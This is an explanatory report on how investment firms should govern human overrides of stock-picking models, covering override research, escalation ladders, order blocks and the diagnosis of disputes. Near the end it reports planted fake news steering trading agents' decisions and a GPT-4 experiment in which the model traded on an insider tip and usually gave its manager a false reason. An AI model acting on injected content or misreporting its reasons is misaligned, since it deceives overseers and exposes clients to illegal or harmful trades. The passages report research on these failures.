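Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, also at a car-parts retailer. Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) concludes from this that a firm should collect what its buyers know and feed it into the algorithm. For example, the buyers might choose which products to carry while the algorithm sets how much goes to each store.

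In *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023) describe a field experiment on about 1,888 retail products. Human adjustments helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. Uncertainty weakens a model, but it may weaken human judgement as well, so a relevant fact that the model lacks is a better reason to override it.

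Doctors override computers even more often than the retailer's managers did. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* cites override rates of 46.2% to 96.2% for systems that check prescriptions against fixed rules. The paper tested a machine-learning system that raised alerts on only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of its recommendations. Doctors probably paid more attention because the warnings were fewer and more relevant, but the comparison is loose because the systems ran in different settings.

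A high acceptance rate isn't necessarily a good sign. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations out of habit, so her agreement carries almost no information. To measure automation bias directly, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. The AI improved their overall accuracy, but in about 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. A time limit didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts, and those who had been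 more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI.

### Do people and AI do better together?

In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people penalised algorithms for mistakes they forgave in humans, as *Human aversion?* (2025) recounts. In 2018, however, Dietvorst and colleagues found that resistance to algorithms fell when people kept some control over the final decision. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described *algorithm appreciation*, in which people are more willing to take the same advice from an algorithm than from a person.

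People can also adopt a model but reject some of its recommendations. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants setting prices in an experimental market readily adopted an algorithm, then often overrode its recommendations, especially when following them looked costly. Fund managers may likewise endorse a model at the annual review but reject its signal to sell a favourite holding at a loss.

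*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to find out whether human control helps overall. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations, and when the person was stronger, adding the AI raised it by 0.46. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

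Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study that used the same screen and the same type of participant for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for firms that rely on overrides to correct a model's mistakes, because people whose judgement is worse than the model's may also be the worst at choosing when to overrule it.

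Generative AI has not changed this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. A firm that compares its analysts before and after they get a model could also fail to test the model alone, and so would not learn whether it does better without them.

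Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across very different experiments. The pattern is consistent with the AI analyst of 2001 to 2018, which improved when its creators added human forecasts as an input. A program set the weight given to each forecast, and nobody had to decide case by case when to overrule the program.

### What reasons and confidence scores change

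There is only weak evidence that explanations help managers tell a good signal from a bad one, as firms often hope. In the pension experiment, half of the participants saw a short rationale with the recommended portfolio. Their final choices incorporated 41% of the advice, compared with 32% for those who saw only the numbers, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways too.

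Explanations can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites studies in which explanations that contrasted possible answers reduced over-reliance on AI but increased under-reliance. In other work, on detecting disinformation, written explanations helped non-experts but led them to trust the AI even when it was wrong. A language model's fluent explanation of a stock's score could have the same effect, particularly if it doesn't describe how the model actually reached the score.

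Confidence scores can change how often people override a model. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a system built around such scores reduced clinicians' override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%, and to 1.7% for predictions with 90–99% confidence. But fewer overrides are an improvement only if the scores are accurate. Before showing them to managers, a firm should check that signals with 70% confidence have been right about 70% of the time.

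### Professionals with slow feedback

Students, shop managers and doctors differ from professional investors in ways that affect both errors. Expertise probably makes aversion more likely. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in a field, which fits the experienced pathologists' lower reliance on AI. But a portfolio manager who faces hundreds of signals a week has some of the same reasons to stop checking as an overworked doctor. Inexperience alone cannot explain the student traders' bubbles, because earlier experiments with professionals produced bubbles in the same kind of market.

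The larger difference is how soon and how clearly people learn whether they were right. A retailer can see within months whether a part has sold, and the pathology researchers had a reference answer for each image. An investor may wait a year for a much noisier answer, so experience does little to correct either error.

Noise also gives investors frequent excuses to abandon a sound model. Over 20 independent disagreements, a model with a 55% win rate has about a two-in-three chance of being wrong at least three times in a row. If managers react to a model's mistakes as people did in the early experiments, most will eventually feel they have proof that the model is broken.

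The retailer's losses are a poor guide to what overrides cost a fund. The retailer's model was right about four times in five, so careless overrides did a lot of damage. If a fund manager overrides half the signals at random from a model that is right 55% of the time, the success rate falls only to 50%. That eliminates the model's advantage, but nobody may notice such a small change for years. The general pattern probably holds at investment firms, especially the tendency to override too indiscriminately, but the percentages don't carry over.

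### Designing the review screen

The most useful change a firm can make is to record the analyst's forecast, confidence and main reasons before showing the model's signal. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites evidence that requiring a decision before revealing AI advice can reduce over-reliance. Order also matters when people don't have to commit to a decision first. In an experiment with shoppers in *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of a product influenced people more when they saw them before user reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either order. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research suggesting that AI suggestions sway people more when they have little time, so rushed analysts most need to record their views first.

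Recording the first view also makes the model's influence measurable. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a workplace experiment, used this order because a final choice that matches the AI's recommendation is otherwise ambiguous: the person may have followed the advice or reached the same answer alone. When the views are numbers, the firm can use a standard measure that Rosbach and colleagues describe, the *weight of advice*:

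weight = (final forecast − first forecast) / (model's forecast − first forecast)

If an analyst first expects a return of 10%, the model forecasts 2% and the analyst settles on 6%, the analyst has given the model a weight of (6 − 10)/(2 − 10), or 0.5. The weight is zero if the analyst ignores the model and one if the analyst fully adopts its forecast. An analyst whose weights are nearly always close to one may have stopped thinking independently, while an analyst whose weights are always near zero is probably not using the model.

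The drawback of committing to a view first is that people tend to give it too much weight. The pension savers chose first and then moved only partway. A firm could reduce this problem by having the analyst record the first view and leaving the decision to a portfolio manager who hasn't yet taken a side. These experiments didn't test that arrangement, and it will help less if the manager already owns the stock.

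The screen should also help analysts weigh the model's latest mistake against its full record. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, researchers told workers that the AI was 85% accurate and might occasionally miss images that looked easy, so that one bad recommendation wouldn't destroy their trust. A fund can show the model's record in all past disagreements, including the number of cases, next to its last call on the stock.

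Anyone who wants to override the model should have to record a relevant fact missing from its inputs, such as a contract signed yesterday, and when that fact became known. An analyst with no such fact may still be right, but retailers' experience suggests that overrides are least likely to help in such cases. The firm should require this only for disagreements large enough to matter, because people who must fill in the same box for every signal will soon do so without thinking.

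## Writing the override and escalation rules

Asking for a missing fact makes people think before they override a model, but it doesn't settle who may act on that fact or how far they may go. A firm has to decide this before a dispute begins, because afterwards each side will prefer the procedure that suits its view of the stock. The rules need to cover which view the firm follows if nobody intervenes, who may depart from it, in which direction, by how much, for what reasons, for how long and with whose signature.

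Few investment firms publish their override and escalation rules. Firms that discuss them in interviews and marketing material describe the general arrangement but leave out size limits, expiry dates and the number of overrides. Supervisors have written in more detail, though mostly for banks.

### Which view wins by default

The default matters because following it takes no effort, while departing from it takes an argument and a signature. Suppose a fund has 2% of its money in a stock. The model now proposes selling all of it, and the analyst wants to raise the holding to 3%. The outcome depends on the arrangement:

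| Arrangement | Position if nobody intervenes | Who has to make a case |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides and people hold a veto | 0% | The analyst |
| The analyst decides and the model challenges | 3% | Whoever speaks for the model |
| A formula blends the two, with 60% of the weight on the model | 1.2% | Nobody |
| A committee settles every conflict | 2% until it meets | Both sides |

Robeco, a Rotterdam asset manager, has described a human veto in its quantitative credit funds, which invest in companies' debt. Patrick Houweling, a portfolio manager and researcher there, told Institutional Investor that the process was 95% systematic, with human analysts contributing the final 5%. The article is undated but mentions the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX, so it is from 2019 or later. Before a fund buys, analysts take a "last look" and ask, in Houweling's words, "Did the model do anything stupid?"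 They search for risks that are hard to quantify, such as fraud or lawsuits, and don't recheck what the model has measured.

This gives people the part of the job where they are most likely to have information the model lacks, and it fits the evidence that people and AI do better when they handle different parts of a task. The 5% is harder to interpret because Houweling did not say whether it refers to the work involved or to the share of purchases that analysts stop. He also gave no results.

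The firm also needs a rule for the money a veto frees. If analysts block five of 100 equal purchases and the cash sits idle, a 10% rise in the market costs the fund about half a percentage point of return, which could be more than the vetoes saved. If the portfolio manager may pick substitutes, the veto becomes a way to choose stocks. Spreading the money over the other 95 purchases keeps it invested without allowing new picks, and raises each purchase only from 1% of the fund to about 1.05%.

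Michael Hunstad, quantitative chief at Northern Trust Asset Management, told Institutional Investor that portfolio managers' decisions produced a third of the excess return of a 25-year-old strategy that buys small US companies. As an example of where people help, he cited the 737 MAX, because a person can react to crashes and a grounding well before they show up in historical financial data. But Hunstad was describing his own firm's product, and the article doesn't explain how the firm calculated that share. He also credited people with judging whether a trade is worth its cost, so part of the gain may have come from lower trading costs rather than better judgement about companies.

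Jonathan White of Rosenberg Equities, the quantitative arm of AXA Investment Managers, was more cautious. His colleagues reviewed whole portfolios for unexpected risks and checked that they had the intended exposures, but he warned against "introducing human biases into these investments". The research on overrides supports White's warning better than Hunstad's claim, though none of it tested a fund like Northern Trust's.

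In the EU, the rules on algorithmic trading still apply to a firm when a person can veto the model's orders. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, classifies trading as algorithmic if a computer sets the price, timing or quantity of an order, even if a person approves each one.

Letting the analyst decide, and using the model to challenge the decision, makes more sense where the model has no clear advantage, as with small, illiquid or distressed companies. The analyst can easily ignore the model's signal under this arrangement, so someone has to argue for it and the analyst has to answer in writing. If the model is a black box, the person arguing for it can't explain the score, and the best available argument is the model's record in similar disagreements.

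MFS Investment Management, a US asset manager, uses a formula to combine the analyst's rating and the model's ranking into a single score for each stock, its managers said in a sponsored interview with Pensions & Investments in 2014. The formula gives more weight to whichever has picked stocks better in that sector. If the model ranks Apple highly and the analyst is neutral, for example, the fund might still own the stock, but probably not as one of its largest positions. The formula narrows the discretion of a named portfolio manager, who is still responsible for the final decisions to buy and sell.

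According to MFS's leaflet *Blended Research* (May 2026), stocks that its analysts rated a buy have averaged 70% of a European share fund since its launch, compared with 30% of the index. Stocks that the model also rated a buy, meaning it ranked them in its top third, made up no more than 35% of the fund. About half or more of the money in the analysts' buys was therefore in stocks that the model ranked lower. Hardly any money was in stocks that analysts rated a sell. A sell rating may work almost like a veto at MFS, or the analysts may have given few companies that rating.

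Any formula also needs a rule for stocks that no analyst has rated. MFS treats them as holds, and they made up 10% of the fund and 23% of the index.

The main drawback of a formula is that it can hide a conflict. Suppose a firm scores a buy as +1, a hold as 0 and a sell as −1, and weights the model and the analyst equally. A stock scores zero if the model rates it a buy and the analyst rates it a sell. It also scores zero if both rate it a hold, although only the first case shows that one of the ratings is wrong. A firm that uses a formula should therefore keep both ratings as well as the score, and have someone look at the stocks where the ratings differ most.

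A committee can discuss each conflict more fully, but it is better suited to a few large disputes because the workload quickly becomes unmanageable. If a fund follows 300 stocks and the model and analysts disagree on a tenth of them each month, spending 20 minutes on each case takes ten hours a month. Discussion may also favour the analyst, who can argue and may be a friend of several members. The car-parts managers made worse overrides when store owners had a stake in the answer, and a committee that hears mainly from someone who favours the stock could have the same problem.

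A firm could default to the model's signal for large, widely followed companies and to the analyst's recommendation for small or distressed ones. It must set the boundary between these groups in advance. Otherwise, portfolio managers could override the model without appearing to, by deciding during a dispute that a company counts as distressed.

### Who may override, and who checks them

Portfolio managers are the natural choice to hold override power because they know the whole portfolio and answer for its results. But answering for the results also makes them unlikely to question a model impartially. In its version of the 2011 guidance, the FDIC warned banks that a model's users are less likely to challenge an output that benefits them. It added that users concentrate on the parts of a model that affect their measured performance or pay, and may take good results as proof that the model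 is sound.

Suppose a model issues 50 buy signals and 50 sell signals on stocks that a manager already owns, and one signal in ten rests on faulty data. A manager who checks only the unwelcome sell signals will find five errors and leave the other five in place. Every correction will favour keeping a stock. Reviewing the overrides alone wouldn't reveal this bias, because each of the five would be justified. Someone else has to check a sample of the undisputed signals.

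The FDIC's guidance called for effective challenge, which it said depended on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the people who build the model and when their pay rewards good reviews. Competence requires knowledge of both the modelling and the business. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the firm and the support of senior management. The guidance suggested testing influence by checking whether reviews had led the bank to change its models or how it used them. An investment firm could test the influence of its override reviewers in the same way, by checking when a review last stopped an override.

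The FDIC also told banks to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how they performed. It thought that frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant the model needed revision. That advice also suits investment firms, although managers may frequently override a stock-picking model only because they dislike being contradicted.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and a third US bank regulator issued new guidance that dropped the passage on overrides and the warning about selective challenge. The Federal Reserve's text retains effective challenge and still encourages managers to question a model, but no longer mentions that their questions may be self-interested. Its nearest equivalents to the passage on overrides are brief references to overlays, adjustments and exceptions. The covering letter cites 15 years of supervisory experience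 and industry feedback as reasons for the revision, but doesn't explain why the regulators dropped the passage on overrides.

The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices caused by poor model management. The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly, and left banks to set suitable controls through their own governance. They also excluded simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A firm that wrote override rules only for the models the guidance covers would have none for a language model that recommends stocks, which is probably the model whose errors it understands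 least.

British supervisors have kept overrides in their guidance. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in effect since May 2024, the Bank of England expects firms to have policies on overrides and to analyse how well the overrides perform. The principles apply to banks, building societies and some large investment firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Most fund managers are therefore outside their scope but can borrow from them.

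The Bank of England applies the principles regardless of technology, and its definition of a model includes models with qualitative output, so a language model's written advice to sell could fall within it. Participants at industry meetings reported by the Bank of England (2026) said that agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions by itself, challenged the idea of keeping a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. A right to override does little good if an AI agent has traded before anyone sees its signal, so a firm that uses such an agent needs to limit what the agent can do without approval.

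### Direction, size and duration

A firm first has to decide what counts as an override, because people can change a signal without editing the model's output directly. The Bank of England's definition of model adjustments covers changes to a model's inputs, assumptions, methodology and output. By that definition, analysts at J.P. Morgan's Intrepid funds made an adjustment whenever they altered a company's earnings prospects in the model. A developer who retunes a model until an unwelcome signal disappears does much the same. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and expects firms to approve, record and date all material changes to trading algorithms.

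Vetoing a sale is riskier than vetoing a purchase, because it leaves the fund exposed to the loss the model predicted, whereas a blocked purchase can cost the fund only the gain it would have made. Sale vetoes also tend to arise when human judgement is least reliable, namely when an analyst likes a low-ranked stock that the fund already owns. A firm could therefore let one portfolio manager block a purchase but require a second signature to block a sale of the same size. An override that starts a trade the model has not proposed deserves at least as much scrutiny, because the manager is choosing the stock without the model's support.

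The size of an override is best measured as the gap between the model's recommended position and the one the manager wants. If the model recommends 3% of the fund and the manager wants 1%, the override is 2% of the fund, however many orders it takes. The firm needs to limit the total of all overrides as well as each one, because 20 overrides of 0.2% move 4% of the fund away from the model's recommendations. A sum of money or a share of the fund is only a rough guide to risk, since 1% in a young drug company can lose far more than 1% in a water utility.

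The rule should list the reasons that justify an override, mainly a relevant fact that the model lacks, and the evidence required to support them. It should also list reasons that don't count, such as the analyst's high conviction, which the recommendation already expresses.

An override without an end date can stay in force after the reason for it has gone. If a manager keeps a stock because the company is about to announce a contract, the override should end when the announcement comes or fails to come. The Bank of England expects firms to set criteria for reducing or removing adjustments to a model's output, and triggers for an investigation when an adjustment stays in place too long. It also expects them to consider whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness mean the model needs repair. A fund could make every override expire after the next quarterly results or 60 trading days,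 whichever comes first. Renewal should require a new reason and approval from someone more senior, because otherwise managers will renew out of habit.

For material models, the Bank of England wants senior managers to support an adjustment and an appropriate authority, such as the risk committee, to approve it. It also wants decision-makers to see the model's results with and without the adjustment. In a fund, whoever signs the override would see the portfolio the model proposed next to the one the manager wants. This may make it obvious how ten separate overrides together change the fund's exposure to one industry, which the signer may not be able to tell from the individual requests.

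The person who signs off on an override has to be both senior and independent of the dispute. In its guidance on monitoring trades, ESMA does not accept the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders. It doesn't accept an IT department either, because IT staff lack the powers and tools to challenge a trader. By the same reasoning, a head of research who hired the analyst and presented the stock to clients is a poor judge of whether the analyst is right.

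### Order limits that traders cannot lift

An approved override still has to pass the firm's order controls, which guard against mistakes and malfunctions. ESMA divides these controls into hard and soft blocks. A *hard block* stops an order that exceeds a limit, for example on price, value or volume, and traders cannot lift it. EU firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks. A *soft block* warns the trader that an order is approaching a limit, and the trader may dismiss the warning. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not require them.

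Suppose a firm sets a hard block at €10 million an order and a soft block at €6 million. An order for €7 million triggers a warning, and the trader must take a deliberate step to continue, such as retyping the order. ESMA recommends this step to make soft blocks effective. The system rejects an order for €12 million, and the trader may not raise the limit or split the order into two of €6 million to get round it. Where an algorithm divides a large order into smaller ones, ESMA expects limits on both the original order and its parts.

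ESMA doesn't let traders override hard blocks, partly because it classes any block that a trader or trading desk can override as soft. The restriction is also practical, because someone who has typed an extra zero believes the order is right and will probably dismiss a warning. A trader who is in a hurry, or trying to recover a loss, has even less reason to stop. A colleague's consent isn't enough either, because ESMA expects a thorough review involving the risk and compliance functions before anyone changes the limit.

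Firms sometimes want to send an order that their controls have blocked. The UK's version of the rules, in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, allows the same narrow exception as the EU's, and ESMA expects firms to put the procedure in writing. ESMA also expects them to count how often each control is triggered, because a limit that stops orders every day may be too low and one that has never stopped an order may be too high.

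These rules concern orders, but a firm can use the same design for overrides. An override of moderate size could trigger a soft block that requires the manager to enter a reason. Above a higher threshold, the system could block the override until a second person approves it. The soft block should appear only when the sum involved is large enough that the manager should stop to think.

### An escalation ladder

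An escalation ladder is a set of levels that a disagreement moves through as it becomes larger or harder to settle. Most disagreements should be settled at the lowest level. Size is the simplest trigger for escalation, but a small case may need to go higher if the manager has already renewed the override, if the person asking for it has a personal interest in the stock, or if it would take total overrides above the cap.

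Some disputes should follow a different escalation route. If an analyst finds a fault in the model's design, such as the misread factory sale, the matter should go to the people who validate the model. The Bank of England expects validation staff to have access to the board or its committees so that they can raise concerns promptly. The portfolio manager can still ask for an override on the one stock while the validators investigate. A blocked order goes to the risk function.

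Neither the Bank of England's principles nor the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance sets a deadline in days for resolving such disputes, specifies what position to hold in the meantime, or provides a procedure for recording dissent. Firms have to design these parts themselves.

The time limit should depend on how quickly the signal loses value. If the signal's half-life is *h* trading days and the firm is willing to lose a share *c* of the expected gain to the review, the longest review it can afford is:

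days = *h* × log₂(1 / (1 − *c*))

With a half-life of 63 trading days and a tolerance of 5%, the firm has almost five days to decide, but with a half-life of ten days it has less than one. When the time runs out, the default should take effect automatically so that nobody can get their way by not holding a meeting.

The rules should also set what position the fund holds during the review. Leaving the position unchanged favors whichever side wants no trade. An analyst who wants to keep a stock could delay a sale for several weeks by asking for more information. Following the default in full avoids this, but the fund may have to reverse the whole trade a week later and pay trading costs twice. A reasonable compromise is to carry out half of the disputed trade at once and wait for a decision on the rest. Nobody should be able to increase a disputed holding while the review is open.

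In an emergency, such as news of an accident or suspected fraud, a portfolio manager should be able to block a purchase or cut a holding immediately and get the required signature within the next two days. This preserves the advantage Hunstad described in the Boeing case. The emergency power should only allow managers to reduce risk, so that they can't easily use it to bypass the escalation ladder.

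Whoever loses the argument should be able to record a dissent before the outcome is known. A few sentences are enough if they include a prediction that events could disprove, such as "profit margins will fall below 20% by the next annual report". The dissent goes in the *override log*, which records each override with its author, reason and size. Without the dissent, the log contains only the winning side's account, and later reviewers may never learn that someone had identified the problem. People will write honest dissents only if they don't suffer for them, so the firm should not let the manager they disagreed with decide their bonus.

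The following thresholds are illustrative and do not come from any firm or supervisor. They are for a $1 billion share fund that follows the model by default and whose signals have a half-life of 63 trading days.

| Size of override, as a share of the fund | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25% | Portfolio manager | Same day |
| Over 0.25% and up to 1% | Portfolio manager, with a second signature from a manager who doesn't own the stock | 2 trading days |
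| Over 1% and up to 2% | Chief investment officer, after written comments from an independent reviewer | 5 trading days |
| Over 2%, or any size if it takes total overrides above 5% | Investment committee, including the head of risk | 10 trading days |

Suppose the fund has 3% of its money, or $30 million, in a maker of medical equipment. The model's score for the company drops, and the model's recommended holding falls to 0.5%. The analyst still rates the stock a buy because a hospital group has just chosen the company as a supplier, and the model's data don't yet include that news. The portfolio manager wants to keep the holding at 3%.

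The override would be 2.5% of the fund, so it goes straight to the committee. It would also raise total overrides from 3% to 5.5% of the fund, which would have been enough to send it there. The portfolio manager sells half of the disputed amount that day, leaving 1.75% of the fund, or $17.5 million, in the stock. If the share price falls 20% during the review, the fund loses $3.5 million, compared with $6 million on the original holding and $1 million on the one the model proposed. If the price rises 20%, the same figures become gains, so the compromise reduces the cost of being wrong in either direction.

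On the eighth day, the committee accepts that the contract is new information but doubts that it justifies the full holding. It allows a 2% holding, an override of 1.5% that takes the total to 4.5%. The fund buys back $2.5 million of shares. If each trade costs 0.5%, selling and rebuying them costs $25,000, or 0.0025% of the fund. The person responsible for the model dissents, predicting that the company will cut its sales forecast at the next quarterly results. The override expires after those results or 60 trading days, whichever comes first. Unless the committee renews it, the fund then moves to whatever position the model proposes.

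A signal with this half-life loses about 10% of its expected gain over the ten-day limit. Because the fund makes half of the trade on the first day, the delay puts only about 5% of the total at risk. Without that interim sale, the firm would need a shorter deadline to keep the loss the same.

A firm can test its thresholds on the previous year's disagreements before adopting them. If they would have sent 12 cases to the committee, members can consider each one properly at a monthly meeting, with occasional extra sessions to meet the deadline. If they would have sent 150, the thresholds are too low, and members will start approving requests without reading them. Once the thresholds are in use, a year with no cases may mean that they are too high, or that managers have learned to ask for slightly less than the amount that needs another signature. A cluster of overrides at 0.95% of the fund,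 just below the 1% threshold, would suggest that managers are doing this.

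## Finding out why they disagree

A committee that knows only how far the model and the analyst disagree can do little more than choose a position between them. In the medical-equipment example, the analyst had a clear reason for keeping the stock, but the model's score might have dropped because profits were weakening, because the shares had become expensive, or because a data vendor had entered a figure in the wrong currency. Each explanation calls for a different decision, and some take only minutes to rule out. A reviewer should start with the quickest checks and stop when one settles the matter.

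| Check | Evidence that settles it | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs right and current? | Company filings, time stamps and a re-run with corrected figures | Whichever side had the right figures |
| Do both views cover the same horizon and benchmark? | The definitions of the rating and the signal | Neither, and the conflict may disappear |
| Does the analyst know something the model lacks? | A dated public document and the list of the model's inputs | The analyst, unless the share price already reflects the news |
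| Is the model outside the conditions it was built for? | A comparison of today's market with the one in its training data | Neither, though it weakens the model's case |
| Is the analyst defending an old position? | Dated notes and an opinion from someone new to the stock | The model, but only slightly |

### Wrong data and mismatched questions

Data errors are easy to prove. For example, a share might trade at $700 when the company earns $50 a share, or 14 times earnings. If the company splits each share into seven and the data feed updates the price to $100 but not the earnings, the stock appears to trade at twice earnings, and a model that favours cheap stocks will rate it a bargain. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the model's main inputs with the latest filing, then correct the figure and run the model again. If the model still gives the same signal, the error didn't cause the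 dispute. The analyst's spreadsheet needs the same check, since its figures may be months old.

Such errors can go undetected for a long time. At a summit described in CFA Institute's *AI Hype Meets Gatekeepers* (2026), James Hadfield, a former risk officer at several investment firms, said that AI in these firms tends to degrade without anyone noticing, as powerful models run on poor data. He added that a chief executive will readily pay $10 million for a new AI system, but that money to clean the data is harder to get.

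Language models bring further data problems. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found recurring errors in their stock advice, including out-of-date figures, misread ratios and wrong sums, though it gives no error rates. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on trading agents, which are language models that can place orders. It cites a test in which the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months earlier than their suppliers had stated. It also describes an experiment in which researchers planted fake financial news, and 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision and about 27% changed the trade.

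Correcting the source may not be enough if the agent keeps a memory. In a fictional example from Ren and colleagues, an altered headline reports an upgrade of the chip company Nvidia. The agent records in its memory that Nvidia's outlook is positive, buys 2,000 shares two days later and another 1,000 two days after that. Correcting only the news feed leaves the false record in place, so the re-run has to start from a clean memory.

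Even with correct data, the analyst's and the model's ratings may measure different things. Suppose both forecast that a stock will return 12% over the next year. The analyst rates it a buy because the firm gives that rating to any stock expected to return more than 10%. The model rates it a sell because it forecasts 15% for the average stock. The model's rating is more useful to a fund that tries to beat an index, and the analyst's to a fund that aims for a fixed return.

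Different time horizons cause similar confusion. A model may forecast a 3% fall over the next month while the analyst expects a 20% rise over the year, and both can be right. The signal is then a reason to delay a purchase by a few weeks rather than abandon it.

### What the analyst knows, and whether the firm may use it

A model that doesn't account for a takeover bid can badly misjudge a stock. Suppose a stock trades at $30 until another company publicly offers $40 a share in cash, and the price jumps to $39. A momentum model rates the stock a buy because it has just risen 30%. But unless a higher bid appears, someone who buys at $39 will receive at most $40, a gain of less than 3%, and the price could fall back to about $30 if the deal collapses. The offer document is enough to show that an analyst who disputes the buy rating is right.

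A lawsuit needs more care, because the reviewer has to ask how much it could cost as well as whether the model's data include it. If a company worth $10 billion faces a $200 million claim, the lawsuit threatens about 2% of its value, which can't by itself justify a forecast 15 points below the model's. If the model is a language model, its input may already have included news of the lawsuit, so the reviewer should check the log of documents it retrieved.

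Before the analyst reveals a fact, however, someone should ask where it came from. A relevant fact that the model lacks makes a good case for an override, but passing it on can be illegal. Information that is material and not public is *inside information*. US courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, while EU and British rules ask whether it would be likely to move the price significantly. An analyst who stands on a public road and counts the lorries leaving a factory is doing research, but one who hears from an executive, in confidence, that the company is about to lose its biggest customer may have inside information.

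If the analyst's disagreement rests on inside information, the case should move at once from the override process to compliance, whether or not the analyst is right. Compliance may bar the firm from trading the stock until the news is public. The analyst shouldn't explain the reason to the portfolio manager or the committee, because passing on inside information can itself break the law. The override log should say only that compliance has taken over the case.

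In the EU and Britain, a veto can also count as insider dealing if the firm uses inside information to cancel an order it placed before learning that information. If compliance restricts the stock, the trading system must block the model's orders too, even though the model's inputs didn't include the information.

A firm can also give a model inside information by accident, for example by letting it read an analyst's notes from a private meeting. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 trade shares, put it under pressure and gave it an insider tip. In most runs the model used the tip, and it usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The strongest instruction not to trade illegally reduced the rate of insider trading to almost zero. Firms therefore have to keep such information away from the model.

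### When the market has changed

A model built on one period's data may fail when market conditions or rules change. In 2008, for example, US regulators temporarily banned short selling in hundreds of stocks, so a strategy that needed to short them couldn't make its trades, even if its forecasts were good.

Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING*, sort uncertainty into five levels, which help to show how far a firm can rely on a model:

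1. Complete certainty, as in Newton's physics.
2. Risk without uncertainty, as in an honest casino that posts its odds.
3. Fully reducible uncertainty, where the casino is honest but players must work out the odds from experience. With enough data, they can.
4. Partially reducible uncertainty, where the casino may be dishonest and its rules change without notice. Some doubt remains even with unlimited data.
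5. Irreducible uncertainty, which no data or method can remove.

Lo and Mueller place finance mostly at the fourth level, and argue that when its models fail, it is nearly always because people used methods suited to a different level. Investors often ask quantitative managers whether they ever override their models, or whether they really believe in them. Lo, who was also chief investment strategist at a quantitative investment firm, and Mueller reply that a manager can believe a model at one level and doubt it at another. For example, the manager may trust the odds estimated from past data but doubt that they still apply.

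Lo and Mueller give the example of a strategy that gains 2% on 55% of days and loses 2% on the rest. Its expected return is 65% a year, with a standard deviation of 53%. If it loses half its money in the first year, they say, a manager who trusts the model could reasonably treat the loss as ordinary bad luck and carry on, though the loss should reduce confidence in the model somewhat.

The loss should greatly reduce confidence in the model. It is close to one standard deviation below zero, but more than two below the expected gain. If the strategy really won on 55% of days, and each day's result were independent of the others, the chance of losing half the money in 252 trading days would be about one in 8,000. A changed market or a faulty model is a much more likely explanation.

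Lo and Mueller recommend two responses when a model is outside its range. The firm can study what has changed and build a better model, or it can admit ignorance and limit the damage with caps on positions or *stop-loss* rules, which shrink a position after a set loss. These responses allow people to intervene, but they don't give managers a general licence to replace the model's stock picks with their own. They also help little in choosing between a model and an analyst, because the analyst's experience may also come from a market that no longer exists.

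Cutting risk can also be a mistake. In August 2007, many funds ran strategies that bought stocks that had fallen and sold stocks that had risen. Khandani and Lo's simulation of one such strategy lost about 25% in three days. Managers who cut their positions between 7 and 9 August locked in their losses and missed a sharp rebound on 10 August.

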